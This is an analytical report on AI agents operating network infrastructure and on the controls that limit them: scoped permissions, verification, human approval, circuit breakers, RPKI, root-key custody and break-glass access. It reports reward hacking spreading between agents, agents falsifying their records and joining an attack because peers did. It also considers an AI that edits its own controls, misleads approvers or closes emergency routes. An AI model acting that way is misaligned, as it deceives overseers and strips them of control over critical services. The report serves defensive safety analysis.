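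Both writers could be right. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year, each lasting an hour. Agents shorten 990 of them to six minutes but turn the other ten into ten-hour outages. The total falls from 1,000 hours to 199, but the worst outages last ten times as long as before. That would be easy to accept for a company's internal tools, but it might not be for a CDN or DNS provider, because a hospital that can manage without its records for an hour may not manage for ten.

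Requiring human approval, as Tane prefers, would prevent much of what Hochstein fears, because an agent could not keep making bad changes unless an engineer kept approving them. This would work only as long as engineers had time to read the proposed changes.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

Operators who use many agents also have to consider how the agents influence one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents on six commercial models. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test. An agent could respond honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could break its instructions by writing code designed only to pass.

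Agents that worked alone rarely cheated. In a team with a shared record of everyone's work, 94% of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted then cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, a third of the agents that saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, a single planted cheat spread from neighbour to neighbour. The OpenAI agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face reasoned similarly, taking part because its peers were.

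Some findings are more reassuring. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test every time it saw an accepted cheat, so not all models share the habit. Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating considerably, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. Most of the effect disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes from the previous one.

Vaid did not test infrastructure work, and most of the experiments began with a cheat that the researcher had planted, so they can't show how often agents would start cheating on a real network. Cheating could still spread there in the same way, because operations agents also read records of earlier work and depend on automatic checks. If an agent silenced an alarm by raising its threshold, and the monitoring software marked the incident as resolved, other agents that read the record might copy the shortcut. The operator's dashboard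 could then show no alarms while many faults remained unrepaired. If so, an operator could not judge a group of agents safe by testing one agent alone.

### Measuring harm per change

Benchmarks and news reports can't show how often agents cause harm in normal service, because benchmark designers choose difficult faults and journalists don't write about routine changes that worked. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 works, found much stronger evidence for diagnosis than for making changes, the same gap as in the vendors' figures. Even studies designed to look at risky actions can have very little data. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that set up and repair infrastructure, the findings on risky actions cover 27 actions in 16 trials.

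There is still no published rate of harmful actions per change, for agents or for people. To produce one, an operator would have to count every change, including the uneventful ones, and record which disrupted a service, exceeded the request or had to be undone. It would also need to separate the easy changes from the risky ones. If agents got all the password resets and engineers got all the routing changes, the agents would look safer regardless of their ability. The fairest method would be to assign suitable incidents to agents or engineers at random, with the usual safeguards for both.

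If engineers caused harm once in 1,000 changes and agents once in 2,000, an operator would need about 47,000 changes from each to detect the difference reliably. Verizon's scripts make that many in about six hours. Engineers would take much longer, so measuring their rate of harm might require data from several companies over months or years.

A low average rate would not answer Hochstein's objection, which concerns rare incidents that may do more damage than all the others combined. Operators could study such incidents in drills on a copy of the network. They would give the agent a fault it was unlikely to solve, measure how long the agent took to call for help, and compare how quickly engineers restored service with and without the agent's earlier attempts.

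## Which technical controls would limit such a system?

Until operators know how often AI agents make harmful changes, they have to limit how much damage one change can do. Engineers developed most of the controls for this before language models existed, to contain their own mistakes.

Suppose a customer leaving a CDN asks it to stop announcing one of the customer's prefixes, 203.0.113.0/24. The CDN's AI agent has to withdraw that prefix without affecting anyone else's. Cloudflare was automating this job in February 2026 when a clean-up task mistakenly withdrew about 1,100 prefixes. An operator can place several controls between such a task and the live network.

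### Permissions and proposals

The agent first needs credentials, which can be limited in scope and duration. For example, they might allow it only to read the routing record and withdraw 203.0.113.0/24, and expire after 15 minutes. *A Framework for LLM Agent-Assisted Network Management with Human-in-the-Loop* (Cui, Xing and Zhang, 2026) proposes registering each agent as a separate user, with its own list of devices and permitted operations such as reading, updating or deleting.

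Permissions like these would have stopped the February task at the first prefix that no customer had asked to remove, provided the list of permitted prefixes came from the customers' requests. If the software that issues credentials had relied on the task's own faulty list, it would have approved every deletion. Narrow permissions also don't prevent the agent from mishandling a prefix it is allowed to change. If it withdraws 203.0.113.0/24 before the customer's new provider has announced it, the customer goes offline.

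Checking permissions adds almost no delay to routine changes, but it slows the response to an emergency when the agent needs access that nobody foresaw. Staff are therefore tempted to grant too much access beforehand. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of the active command-line users of its coding agent had written standing permissions for shell commands, many of which let the agent run almost any command.

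The operator can also separate proposing a change from carrying it out. Bilal and colleagues divide an agent's tools into those that read, propose, and execute. In this example, the agent would draft the withdrawal, and a separate program with its own credentials would execute it once the checks had passed. With the change, the agent would submit the conditions that must hold before it is made, a list of the checks completed, a staged rollout plan, the triggers for undoing the change, and links to the evidence.

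Separating the agent that proposes changes from the program that commits them helps most when the agent has been misled, for example by false information or hidden instructions in a support ticket or log entry. Bilal and colleagues would let an agent use such text to form a hypothesis, but not to justify a change without an independent check. The text could then lead to a bad proposal but could not alter the network by itself. These protections fail if the committing program accepts whatever it receives. Separation adds very little time, and nearly all the delay comes from the checks.

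### Checking the change against a model of the network

Network verification can test the withdrawal before any router receives it. The best-known tool is Batfish, which Brown, Fogel and colleagues (2023), in *Lessons from the evolution of the Batfish configuration analysis tool*, developed from a research prototype into a product that large companies use. Batfish works in three steps:

1. It reads the configuration of every router and translates each manufacturer's language into a common form.
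2. It simulates how the routers would exchange routes until nothing changed any more, which gives the forwarding table of each router.
3. It checks whether the operator's rules hold for all possible packets.

Batfish uses binary decision diagrams to represent very large sets of packets compactly, so it doesn't have to test them one by one. The whole analysis takes minutes for networks with thousands of devices.

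The rules resemble those in Cornetto, and can also forbid traffic from reaching a certain place or going round in a loop. Bilal and colleagues stress that the rules should hold even while a change is under way. Routers don't all update at the same moment, so a network can pass through an unsafe state on its way from one safe state to another.

For 203.0.113.0/24, Batfish could catch a typing error that would also cut off a neighbouring prefix, but it could not check whether the customer had asked to leave. In February, a verifier with a complete model would have correctly predicted that thousands of prefixes would disappear, but it would have flagged the change only if somebody had written a rule that they should stay. Batfish also takes the announcements of neighbouring networks as given, so it doesn't predict how those networks would react.

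Verification also misses whatever its model of the network leaves out. Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, most of them at Google, tried the verification tool Batfish on 1,500 configurations from routers in live use (*Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification*, 2025). All 1,500 failed at the first step because they used features that Batfish did not support. In the group's survey of 30 network engineers, only 30% had tried a verification tool. Among those who knew such tools, 74% named missing features as one of the biggest obstacles.

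After a failure at the first step, the operator at least knows there is no answer, but Krentsel and colleagues also got a wrong answer. They connected three routers in a line, and Batfish reported that the middle router could not reach one of its neighbours. On the manufacturer's own software, all three could reach one another. Batfish's model had ignored one router's address because the line that set it came earlier in the configuration file than the model was built to handle. This was a false alarm, but a similar error could hide a real fault.

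Brown and colleagues trace most such errors to behaviour that manufacturers never documented, such as what a router does when its configuration refers to a filter that doesn't exist. They now test for these cases systematically and point out that even an imperfect model finds serious mistakes.

Krentsel and colleagues would replace the simulation with emulation, which runs the manufacturers' real router software on ordinary computers. Batfish then checks the resulting forwarding tables. A copy of a 30-router part of their network took 12 to 17 minutes to start and about three more to settle. That is quick enough for planned work but slow for an outage, although an operator could keep the copy running. *Aether* (2026) likewise finds that emulation captures manufacturers' quirks but needs much more computing power. Emulation still misses hardware faults, and it can miss faults that depend on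 timing, because routers may settle differently depending on which message arrives first.

### Approvals that people give without reading

The committing program could next ask a person to approve the withdrawal. That person can catch mistakes that no verifier has a rule for, such as a customer naming the wrong prefix. But people who see many requests stop paying attention, a problem that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

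Anthropic measured how often people refuse dangerous commands from an AI agent, using 1,053 paid testers who did coding work with its agent. Partway through each session, the research company running the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated classifier reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands regardless of how long the session had lasted.

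Requiring two people to approve each change would still let most dangerous changes through if each person independently caught 13.6% of them. Together they would catch about 25% (1 − 0.864²), falling to about 10% after each had reviewed 50 requests.

Adding a person to the automated check helped even less. The classifier let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those. If they had refused these as often as the rest, they would have refused about 16. The commands the classifier missed therefore seem to have been harder for people to spot too, though six is a small number. Together, the testers and the classifier stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

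Anthropic sells the product it was testing, and the testers were not network engineers managing their own systems. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on Anthropic's post of the same name, Willison (2026) accepts that the automated check is better than constant requests for approval but notes that it still misses 11% of dangerous commands. Willison wants independent confirmation and would prefer to run agents without access to anything they could use to cause harm. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

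People seem to pay more attention when they have something substantial to judge. Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of individual permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. An operator could therefore ask for fewer, more substantial approvals. Cui and colleagues propose showing the reviewer how fresh the data is, how much of the network the change affects and what would probably happen if nobody acted. The reviewer could then approve, reject, modify or postpone the change.

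To choose which changes a person sees, Bilal and colleagues propose a score:

risk = α × blast radius + β × novelty + γ × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is how thoroughly existing tests exercise the parts of the configuration that would change. The operator sets the weights α, β and γ. Withdrawing one prefix at a customer's request would score low, while a change that withdrew 4,306 prefixes would score high on blast radius and novelty and would go to a person. Nobody has validated this proposed score on a live network. Bilal and colleagues also suggest sending a request back for clarification if two different changes would both pass every check but send traffic along different paths.

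Approval is the slowest of the everyday controls, because a careful reviewer needs minutes and a second reviewer may be asleep or in another time zone.

### Releasing the change in stages

A staged rollout applies an approved change to a small part of the system first. Cloudflare requires each team to define beforehand which measurements show success or failure, how the rollout should proceed, and what to do if a step fails. Staged rollouts protect against faults that show up quickly under real traffic, but they miss dormant ones like the defect behind Microsoft's outage in November 2026.

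Withdrawals are hard to roll out in stages. A CDN usually announces the same prefix from many cities. If it withdraws the prefix only in Miami, Miami's visitors go to servers in another city, and every measurement may look healthy. The same would be true at nearly every later stage, and the customer would go offline only when the CDN withdrew the prefix from the last city. Rolling out the change a few customers at a time works better. In February, a first stage of a few dozen prefixes would have cut off their owners immediately, and the rollout could have stopped there. But when the change affects only one prefix of one customer, as in this example, there is no smaller group to test it on.

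Rolling out a change in stages can take minutes, hours or even weeks longer. Cloudflare says that changing the whole network almost instantly is useful in many cases but rarely necessary.

### A 1% cap on withdrawals

A circuit breaker counts changes and halts them when there are too many or they come too fast. The table shows how different caps would have affected Cloudflare's February task, assuming that the task withdrew a steady 22 prefixes a minute and could not resume until a person restarted it.

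| Cap, as a share of the 4,306 prefixes | Withdrawn before the task stops | Time from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4 | 11 seconds |
| 1% | 43 | 2 minutes |
| 5% | 215 | 10 minutes |
| 10% | 430 | 20 minutes |
| No cap (the actual outage) | About 1,100 | 50 minutes |
| No cap and no engineer | 4,306 | 3 hours 16 minutes |

A 1% cap would have stopped the task 15 minutes before anyone at Cloudflare started investigating. A 10% cap would have triggered too late to give the first warning. The circuit breaker also has to count the prefixes in a request before the request runs. Otherwise, a single command could withdraw thousands of prefixes before the count reached the 1% limit of 43.

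To keep the loss at 43 withdrawals, the breaker has to stop the task until a person restarts it. If it only slowed the task to 43 withdrawals an hour, the task would still empty the whole list in about four days.

A circuit breaker does not distinguish important prefixes from unimportant ones. All 43 might belong to hospitals, and a mistaken withdrawal of 203.0.113.0/24 alone would never trip it. The breaker does not noticeably delay ordinary work, but it can block a large, legitimate change, such as the US Department of Agriculture's withdrawal of 3,122 prefixes in 2025. An operator would have to approve such a change separately, possibly during an emergency.

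After the outage, Tuber and Trumic promised a circuit breaker that would detect prefixes disappearing too quickly or too broadly. They also want it to trip on signals from customers' own services, which might catch a small but important loss.

The same idea can limit an agent's persistence. Bilal and colleagues suggest budgets for how many commands an agent may run, how long it may take and how much risk it may incur before it has to stop or call a person. Anthropic's auto mode uses a simple version, returning to manual approvals after three blocked commands in a row or 20 in a session. Such a limit would suit the agents in Incident-Arena that kept changing settings they had already fixed.

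### Undoing the change and recording it

If the withdrawal turns out to be wrong, automatic rollback can announce the prefix again. New announcements spread faster than withdrawals, which helps this kind of repair. In February, restoring the deleted settings took much longer than announcing the prefixes again. Tuber and Trumic propose taking snapshots of the settings, keeping them apart from the database that customers edit, and restoring the last good one almost instantly.

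Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, but only once someone or something detects it. It cannot undo a data leak or restore lost backups. It also fails when the older version has the same defect, as Microsoft's engineers discovered in November. Preparing for rollback adds little delay, though a false alarm can reverse a good change and leave the original problem in place.

The last control is a log that the agent can add to but not alter. Cui and colleagues would record the time, the agent's identity, the data and model version behind the proposal, the reviewer's decision and the command that finally ran. The log would let engineers find out whether the customer, the agent or the reviewer had made the mistake that led to the withdrawal of 203.0.113.0/24, though it would not prevent the withdrawal. Because agents can falsify their own records, as some of OpenAI's did, the routers and the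 committing program should write the log, and a separate organisation should hold a copy.

An accurate log shows what the agent did, but it contains only the agent's own account of why. A log is useless if nobody reads it. Writing one takes almost no time, but storing it securely costs money, and it may contain customers' private data.

### What Cloudflare has finished building

Cloudflare has since completed its "Fail Small" programme, one of the most detailed public examples of these controls at a large provider. The company built a system called Snapstone that packages a configuration change, releases it gradually, monitors the effects and automatically reverses it if they are bad. Most of the company's internal changes no longer reach the whole network at once. Engineers can bring any type of setting under Snapstone, including the kinds of file and switch that caused the outages in November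 and December 2025.

Software that receives a setting it cannot read now keeps the last good version where possible. If the oversized file from November were sent again, the servers would keep using the previous one. If they had no previous version, they would let visitors through without checking for bots. For most websites that is better than an outage, but a fault can then temporarily switch off a security check.

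Cloudflare has also started to run separate copies of some services for different groups of customers. Workers, its service for running customers' programs, has one copy that handles only non-paying customers, and new versions go there first. The system should reverse a bad version after it has affected only a small share of those customers. Cloudflare started more than 50 releases of the Workers software in one week, with several in progress at once. Releasing software in stages therefore delays each change but doesn't necessarily reduce how many changes an operator can make.

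The programme uses AI to review code. Cloudflare's engineers turned lessons from past incidents into written rules, which AI reviewers apply to the entire codebase. One rule forbids the use, except in tests, of a shortcut that crashes a program when a value is missing. If code appears to break a rule, a person has to review it. Cloudflare believes these rules would have blocked the code behind both 2025 outages. That is plausible, but the company wrote the rules with those outages in mind, and a new kind of mistake may not break any rule.

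Cloudflare describes the programme as complete for the November and December outages. Its announcement doesn't mention February's outage or the promised breaker on withdrawals.

### Checks by other networks

All the controls described so far belong to the operator, so an AI system that runs the operator's whole network might be able to change them. Other organisations hold some controls that the system could not change.

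RPKI lets networks reject false routes. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it and the smallest block that network may announce, given as a maximum prefix length. Other networks download these records and check each announcement against them. A route is valid if a record matches it, invalid if records cover its addresses but none matches, and unknown if no record covers them. If YouTube had published a record in 2008 for 208.65.152.0/22 that allowed prefixes as long as /24, another network's announcement of any of those addresses would have been invalid.

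| Announcement | Announced by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 | YouTube | Valid |
| 208.65.153.0/24 | Pakistan Telecom | Invalid, because the record names another network |
| 208.65.153.0/24 | YouTube | Valid |
| 208.65.153.0/25 | YouTube | Invalid, because the block is smaller than the record allows |

Networks that dropped invalid routes would have ignored Pakistan Telecom's announcement. They would also have ignored the /25 blocks that YouTube announced to counter it, but YouTube would have had little need for those blocks.

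Invalid routes rarely spread to more than a third of the internet because enough large networks reject them, according to Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs*. The article also reports that Chinese networks raised the share of their routes with signed records from 4% to 81% in a few months of 2026.

*Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured where traffic goes when somebody announces an invalid route. The study traced paths from 1,811 networks towards 2,764 IPv6 prefixes. Fewer than 10% of the traces went only towards the invalid route when a legitimate one also existed, compared with about a quarter when none did.

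Strict filtering can cut off legitimate networks, because most invalid routes are honest mistakes. Internet Society's *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes* attributes more than 96% of invalid routes in the IPv4 routing table to misconfiguration. Kentik describes how a mistaken record took North Korea's small network offline. APNIC's *Routing security in APAC* (2026) finds that operators publish records readily but put off filtering, partly because they fear dropping legitimate traffic.

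RPKI checks only the network at the start of a route, not the path that follows. A newer record that lists a network's legitimate providers would help with paths, but APNIC's *RPKI's 2025 year in review* (2026) found one for only about 0.5% of networks. More importantly for this example, RPKI cannot prevent a withdrawal. If an AI system stopped announcing its operator's prefixes, other networks could not restore them. RPKI therefore protects the rest of the internet from such a system much better than it protects the operator's customers.

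### The DNS root key

DNS has an even stricter outside control. DNSSEC signatures depend on a single key for the root zone. IANA, the authority that coordinates the internet's names and numbers, keeps this key inside tamper-resistant devices that can destroy it if somebody interferes with them. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out who can use the key. A community witness explains in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) that the devices never connect to a network.

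To activate a device and use the key, at least three of seven officers must be present with their smartcards. All seven come from separate organisations with no connection to ICANN, its affiliate that runs IANA, or Verisign. Restoring the key from a backup requires a different secret, which is divided among seven people, any five of whom can reassemble it.

The officers meet at a formal ceremony. IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* lists at least a dozen people who must attend, including an administrator who follows a script, a witness who records every departure from it, two people who open separate safes, and an outside auditor. Members of the public can attend too. Even an AI system that ran every root server could not activate the key, because it can't insert a smartcard or open a safe.

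The ceremony offers limited protection because the root key signs only the list of keys that may sign the zone. Those signatures can run up to 180 days ahead. Verisign signs the zone's contents with another key on that list, so a bad entry that got past the cross-checks at Verisign would still carry a valid signature.

Shared custody like this is also far too slow for routing. Under its rules, IANA must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice. According to IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers*, the current root key dates from April 2024 and began signing only in October 2026. An operator could not use shared custody to withdraw 203.0.113.0/24, but could use it for decisions that should be rare, such as raising the 1% cap or changing who may approve changes.

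### Dividing control

An operator could also divide the work between three organisations. One company's model would propose the withdrawal, a second company's model would review it, and a third organisation would hold the credentials to commit it. An error or an abusive order would have to pass all three. This would no longer be single-AI control, because no single system would have commit authority.

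How well three reviewers protect against errors depends on how independent their mistakes are, as when one agent reviews another's work. If all three share a flaw, adding a fourth with the same flaw would not help. In Anthropic's study, even people and a classifier appeared to miss some of the same commands, and two language models probably have more in common than either has with a person. Separate organisations would still help against an abusive order, because someone at each could refuse it.

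Differences between systems can also cause failures. In Google's network, one manufacturer's router sent an unusual but valid announcement that crashed another manufacturer's routing software, taking down part of the network. Agents from different developers might similarly misread one another's proposals.

### If the system can change the controls or persuade the approver

These controls depend on software that issues credentials, counts withdrawals and stores logs. If the AI system also administers the machines running that software, it can edit its own controls. Even without that access, it might persuade a person to edit them, particularly if that person relies on the system for information.

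| Control | If the system can edit the operator's software | If the system can mislead an approver |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Fail | Hold, unless the approver can widen them |
| Separate commit authority | Fails | Holds only as well as the other checks |
| Network verification | Fails | Holds, if it reads configurations from the routers and the approver can't waive it |
| Human approval | Fails, if only software enforces it | Fails |
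| Staged rollout and rollback | Fail | Hold, unless the approver can skip them |
| Circuit breaker | Fails | Holds until somebody raises the cap |
| Logs | Hold, if another organisation has copies | Hold, though a reader may accept a false explanation |
| Route checks by other networks | Hold | Hold |
| Custody of the root key | Holds | Holds, unless it misleads several independent people |

Nearly all the controls that would protect the departing customer are in the upper part of the table. The controls that still work despite both problems protect other networks, the root key and the record of events. The operator should therefore keep the breaker, the verifier and the committing program on separate machines, under credentials that the agent cannot obtain. AWS already follows part of this principle by excluding most permission changes from its agent's standard role.

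Fixed limits are less open to persuasion than judgement is, because a breaker set at 43 trips at 43 however good the argument against it. Anthropic's auto mode has a category of actions that the classifier is designed never to approve, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. A user who wants one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Fixed limits are crude and will sometimes block a change that would have ended an outage.

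Approvers are harder to protect. They can get evidence from the routers and outside observation points instead of the agent's summary, and they can call the customer. But an operator that adopted AI because it had too few engineers will not have many people to do this.

### Testing the controls

Operators could test most of these claims without waiting for an accident. They could test approvals by repeating Anthropic's method, occasionally putting a harmless but clearly wrong proposal into the real queue and counting how many reviewers reject it. Small trials would prove little, because an operator would need about 300 such proposals without a miss to be 95% confident that reviewers miss fewer than one bad change in 100, and about 3,000 for one in 1,000.

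Verification is easier to test. Krentsel and colleagues ran the same configurations through Batfish's simulation and real router software, then used Batfish to list every difference. An operator could run the same comparison regularly on its own network and give agents less authority wherever the simulation and the router software disagreed. It could also measure shared flaws by giving the same bad changes to models from several developers and counting how many none of them caught.

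People who did not build a control should choose the cases used to test it. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's classifier with synthetic examples. Anthropic then improved the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Over both sets of attacks, the share that the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. By using unseen attacks, Apollo could check whether the classifier had improved generally or only on the known examples.

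The hardest test would use an isolated copy of the network and an agent with the same authority as the real one. Outside evaluators would replay the February fault and, separately, give the agent a goal it could reach only by exceeding the 1% cap. The controls would pass if the copy never lost more than 43 prefixes and the outside log recorded every attempt to change the cap.

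## Could people take control back?

If an AI system got past those controls, engineers would have to take the network back from it. Someone would first have to notice the harm, reach the network by a route that did not depend on the AI system, and have the authority to stop the system. The engineers would then have to run the service themselves, starting from a configuration they could trust. Several of these steps failed together during Facebook's 2021 outage.

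### How Facebook locked itself out

On 4 October 2021 Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Facebook (2021) explained the next day that a command run during routine maintenance had cut every connection on its backbone, the private network that links its data centres. The command was meant to measure the backbone's capacity. An audit tool should have blocked it, but the tool had a bug.

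Facebook's DNS servers then made the outage worse. They are programmed to stop announcing their addresses over BGP when they can't reach the data centres, because that usually indicates an unhealthy connection. This time they all lost contact at once, so they all stopped announcing their addresses. The servers still worked, but nobody outside could reach them to look up Facebook's address.

The engineers had lost their usual remote access because it ran over the network that had failed. Their out-of-band access, a separate connection for managing equipment in emergencies, was down too, and many of their diagnostic tools did not work without DNS. Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed their entry. The routers are also hard to modify, even with physical access.

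Facebook considers the slower recovery a fair trade, since the same security protects it every day and such outages should be rare. An operator that feared its own AI system would have to judge the trade differently, because the system would already have valid credentials, and locked doors and hardened routers would mainly slow the people trying to stop it. If the company had cut its network staff because an AI did their work, it would also have fewer people to send to its data centers.

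### Noticing, and deciding to stop

Facebook at least knew immediately that something was wrong. Less obvious harm can continue for weeks, as it did at OpenAI, and even a large outage can seem to be over when it isn't. Early in its November 2026 outage, Microsoft posted on its status account that the impact on customers was "now fully resolved", according to Hindustan Times. Customers continued to have problems for many more hours. If one AI system both ran a service and reported on its health, a false all-clear could last longer, so the operator would need measurements from outside its own network.

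Somebody then has to decide whether to switch the system off, which is itself disruptive. Let C be the hours of disruption that switching it off would cause, L the hours lost if it is at fault and stays on, and p the probability that it is at fault. If switching it off would prevent the whole loss, doing so is the better choice when

p > C / L

Suppose a faulty system would disrupt service for 50 hours if left in control. If engineers can take over with only two hours of disruption, they should do so once they think there is a 4% chance that the system is faulty. If they are out of practice and the handover would disrupt service for 20 hours, they should wait until that chance reaches 40%.

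Governments also have no clear rule for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and there is no consensus on the best warning signs, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues. They want developers to set escalation procedures and practise them regularly, and governments to consider mandatory incident reports. They also warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the danger. If one AI system controlled internet infrastructure, its operator would have given it those resources from the start.

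A partial stop would make the decision easier. Eurasia Review's *The Cloud Is Back, Who Lets The AI Act Again?* suggests that a customer should be able to stop an agent from spending money while still letting it read records and prepare drafts. A network operator could similarly revoke an agent's credentials for making changes but keep its read access. The agent could still help engineers find faults, so C would be smaller. This would work better for a clumsy agent than a deceptive one, whose advice the engineers couldn't trust.

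The people authorized to stop the agent must be able to do so during the failure. The Eurasia Review article points out that the agent, the override and the backup application may all depend on one sign-in service. A manager might count them as three separate safeguards and lose all three when that service goes down.

### Break-glass access and drills

Cloudflare had this kind of dependency during its outages in November and December 2025. It uses its own security products to protect its internal systems, and those products kept staff from the tools they needed for repairs. The login page for Cloudflare's dashboard also uses the company's own test for telling people from bots. When that test was down in November, customers who weren't already logged in and had no API token could not change their settings.

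"Break-glass" access is an emergency way into a system. At Cloudflare, it lets certain people raise their own permissions to deal with a severe incident. Before the repair programme that followed the outages, only a handful of people had this access, and it worked for only a few tools. Cloudflare has since built backup ways to authorise staff for 18 key services, along with emergency scripts and proxies. Small teams practised first, and more than 200 staff took part in a company-wide engineering drill on 7 April 2026.

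A drill like this can reveal an expired password or a missing instruction before an emergency does. A successful drill is good evidence that the participants can use the emergency routes under the drill's conditions. Cloudflare does not report how long staff took to get in or whether any of the 18 routes failed, so outsiders can't tell how well its drill went. No drill covers every kind of failure. Facebook had run "storm" drills for years, taking a service, a data centre or a whole region offline, but it had never simulated the loss of its backbone.

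Those drills had not covered this kind of failure and did not help engineers get into the buildings, but they did help Facebook later in the outage. Power use at individual data centres had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return of traffic could have put electrical systems and caches at risk. Engineers knew from the drills how to raise the load gradually, and the services came back without a second crash.

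Cloudflare's drill prepared it for a broken network. An AI system that resisted its operators would be harder to deal with, because it might know the emergency routes and could close them first. Even a well-behaved system might break them by accident. Cloudflare says that automation keeps its emergency routes working, but if an AI system ran that automation, the routes would depend on the system they were meant to bypass. The keys and the list of people allowed to use them should be stored where the AI system can't change them, and a person should test the routes by hand. The operator also has to protect the routes carefully, since an intruder could use them too.

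### Whether staff could still do the work

Once inside, engineers need to understand what they find. During Microsoft's outage, Hindustan Times asked technology executives about "comprehension debt", which builds up when AI agents change a system faster than people can follow. The system works until something unusual happens, and then no engineer understands enough of it to find the cause quickly. Govind Rammurthy, who runs the security company eScan, said that people notice this gap only during a failure, when they most need to understand the system.

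The executives offered opinions rather than measurements, and some sell services for dealing with the problem. Microsoft had not blamed AI-written code for the outage. Large systems were also hard to understand before AI wrote any of them, so a fair test would compare how long engineers take to diagnose similar faults in human-written and AI-written code.

An AI operator could cause both comprehension debt and loss of skill at the same time. The two problems are different. Even an experienced engineer can struggle to understand a system that changed last week, and knowing a system's design well doesn't prevent an engineer from being slow to repair it after two years without practice.

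The measured evidence on skill retention comes from other professions. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' manual control was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. Engineers taking over a network would need much the same abilities, because they would have to work out what state it was in before they could safely change it.

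*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, examined colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI help. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients. In the few months after, they found one in only 22.4%. The study was observational, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. No comparable measurement has been published for network engineers, whose work may well be different, but these results make it hard to assume that skills will survive without practice.

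Some organisations can switch to paper when their systems fail. McBeth (2026), in *Waikato IT outage leaves hospital staff using pen and paper*, reports that staff at New Zealand's Waikato Hospital and smaller hospitals in the district worked with pen and paper for more than 11 hours in July 2026, after Waikato Hospital's main and backup network connections failed together. A CDN can't answer web requests on paper, so its engineers would still need software, though they would have to do much less with it.

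If engineers made Verizon's 190,000 daily changes themselves, at five minutes each, the work would take almost 2,000 people on eight-hour shifts. About 20 people could handle the most urgent 1%. Running a network by hand would therefore mean postponing most changes, leaving the data planes on their existing settings and making only urgent repairs. Fixed-rule scripts could do some of the work if the company had kept them in working order. Customers might hardly notice for a day, but the postponed security fixes and capacity changes would soon cause problems.

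### Hamilton's slow return

Engineers who have regained control still have to find out what the system did. Eurasia Review describes how, after Microsoft's outage, residents of Hamilton, New Zealand, could pay a bill at the city council's counter on 13 November but not online. Even after Microsoft's services began to recover, the council kept its own closed over the weekend, checked them, and brought them back one at a time. They were all working again by the afternoon of Monday 16 November.

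Microsoft could tell the council that its cloud was working properly, but not which payments and applications had gone through. Brazil's National Council of Justice faced a similar uncertainty and suspended procedural deadlines for two days, because lawyers could not reliably receive the emailed codes they needed to file documents.

AI agents make this stage riskier because they may resume unfinished work by themselves. The Eurasia Review article gives the example of a hospital's purchasing agent that orders supplies just before its connection drops. The supplier accepts the order, but the agent never receives the confirmation. If it places the order again when the connection returns, the hospital gets two shipments.

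Software designers often guard against this with idempotent commands, which have the same effect whether they run once or several times. Withdrawing a prefix is idempotent, but repeating the command can still be dangerous. Suppose an agent withdraws 203.0.113.0/24 and then loses its connection. The customer phones to report the mistake, and an engineer announces the prefix again. If the agent reconnects and repeats its command, it takes the customer offline a second time. Before repeating the command, the agent would need to check the current state of the network and whether it still had permission, as well as whether its last command had succeeded.

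Returning to a known good state is also harder after an AI system has been at work for some time. Snapshots of old settings help when engineers know which change caused the trouble and when. If a system made 190,000 changes a day and misbehaved for three days before anyone noticed, restoring the last trusted snapshot would discard 570,000 changes. Most of them would probably be sound, and some would be customers' own requests. Engineers would have to keep changes they could not trust, cancel work that people relied on, or examine the changes one by one, as Hamilton did on a much smaller scale.

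### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act comes close to requiring that people be able to take over from high-risk AI systems. *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers should be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act's introductory text, in an extract published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, adds that the system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits it can't override, and that overseers need the competence, training and authority to do the job.

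For a network, a safe state might mean that routers keep forwarding traffic under their existing settings while the AI system makes no further changes. But the oversight article does not require an operator to show that its staff could then run the network.

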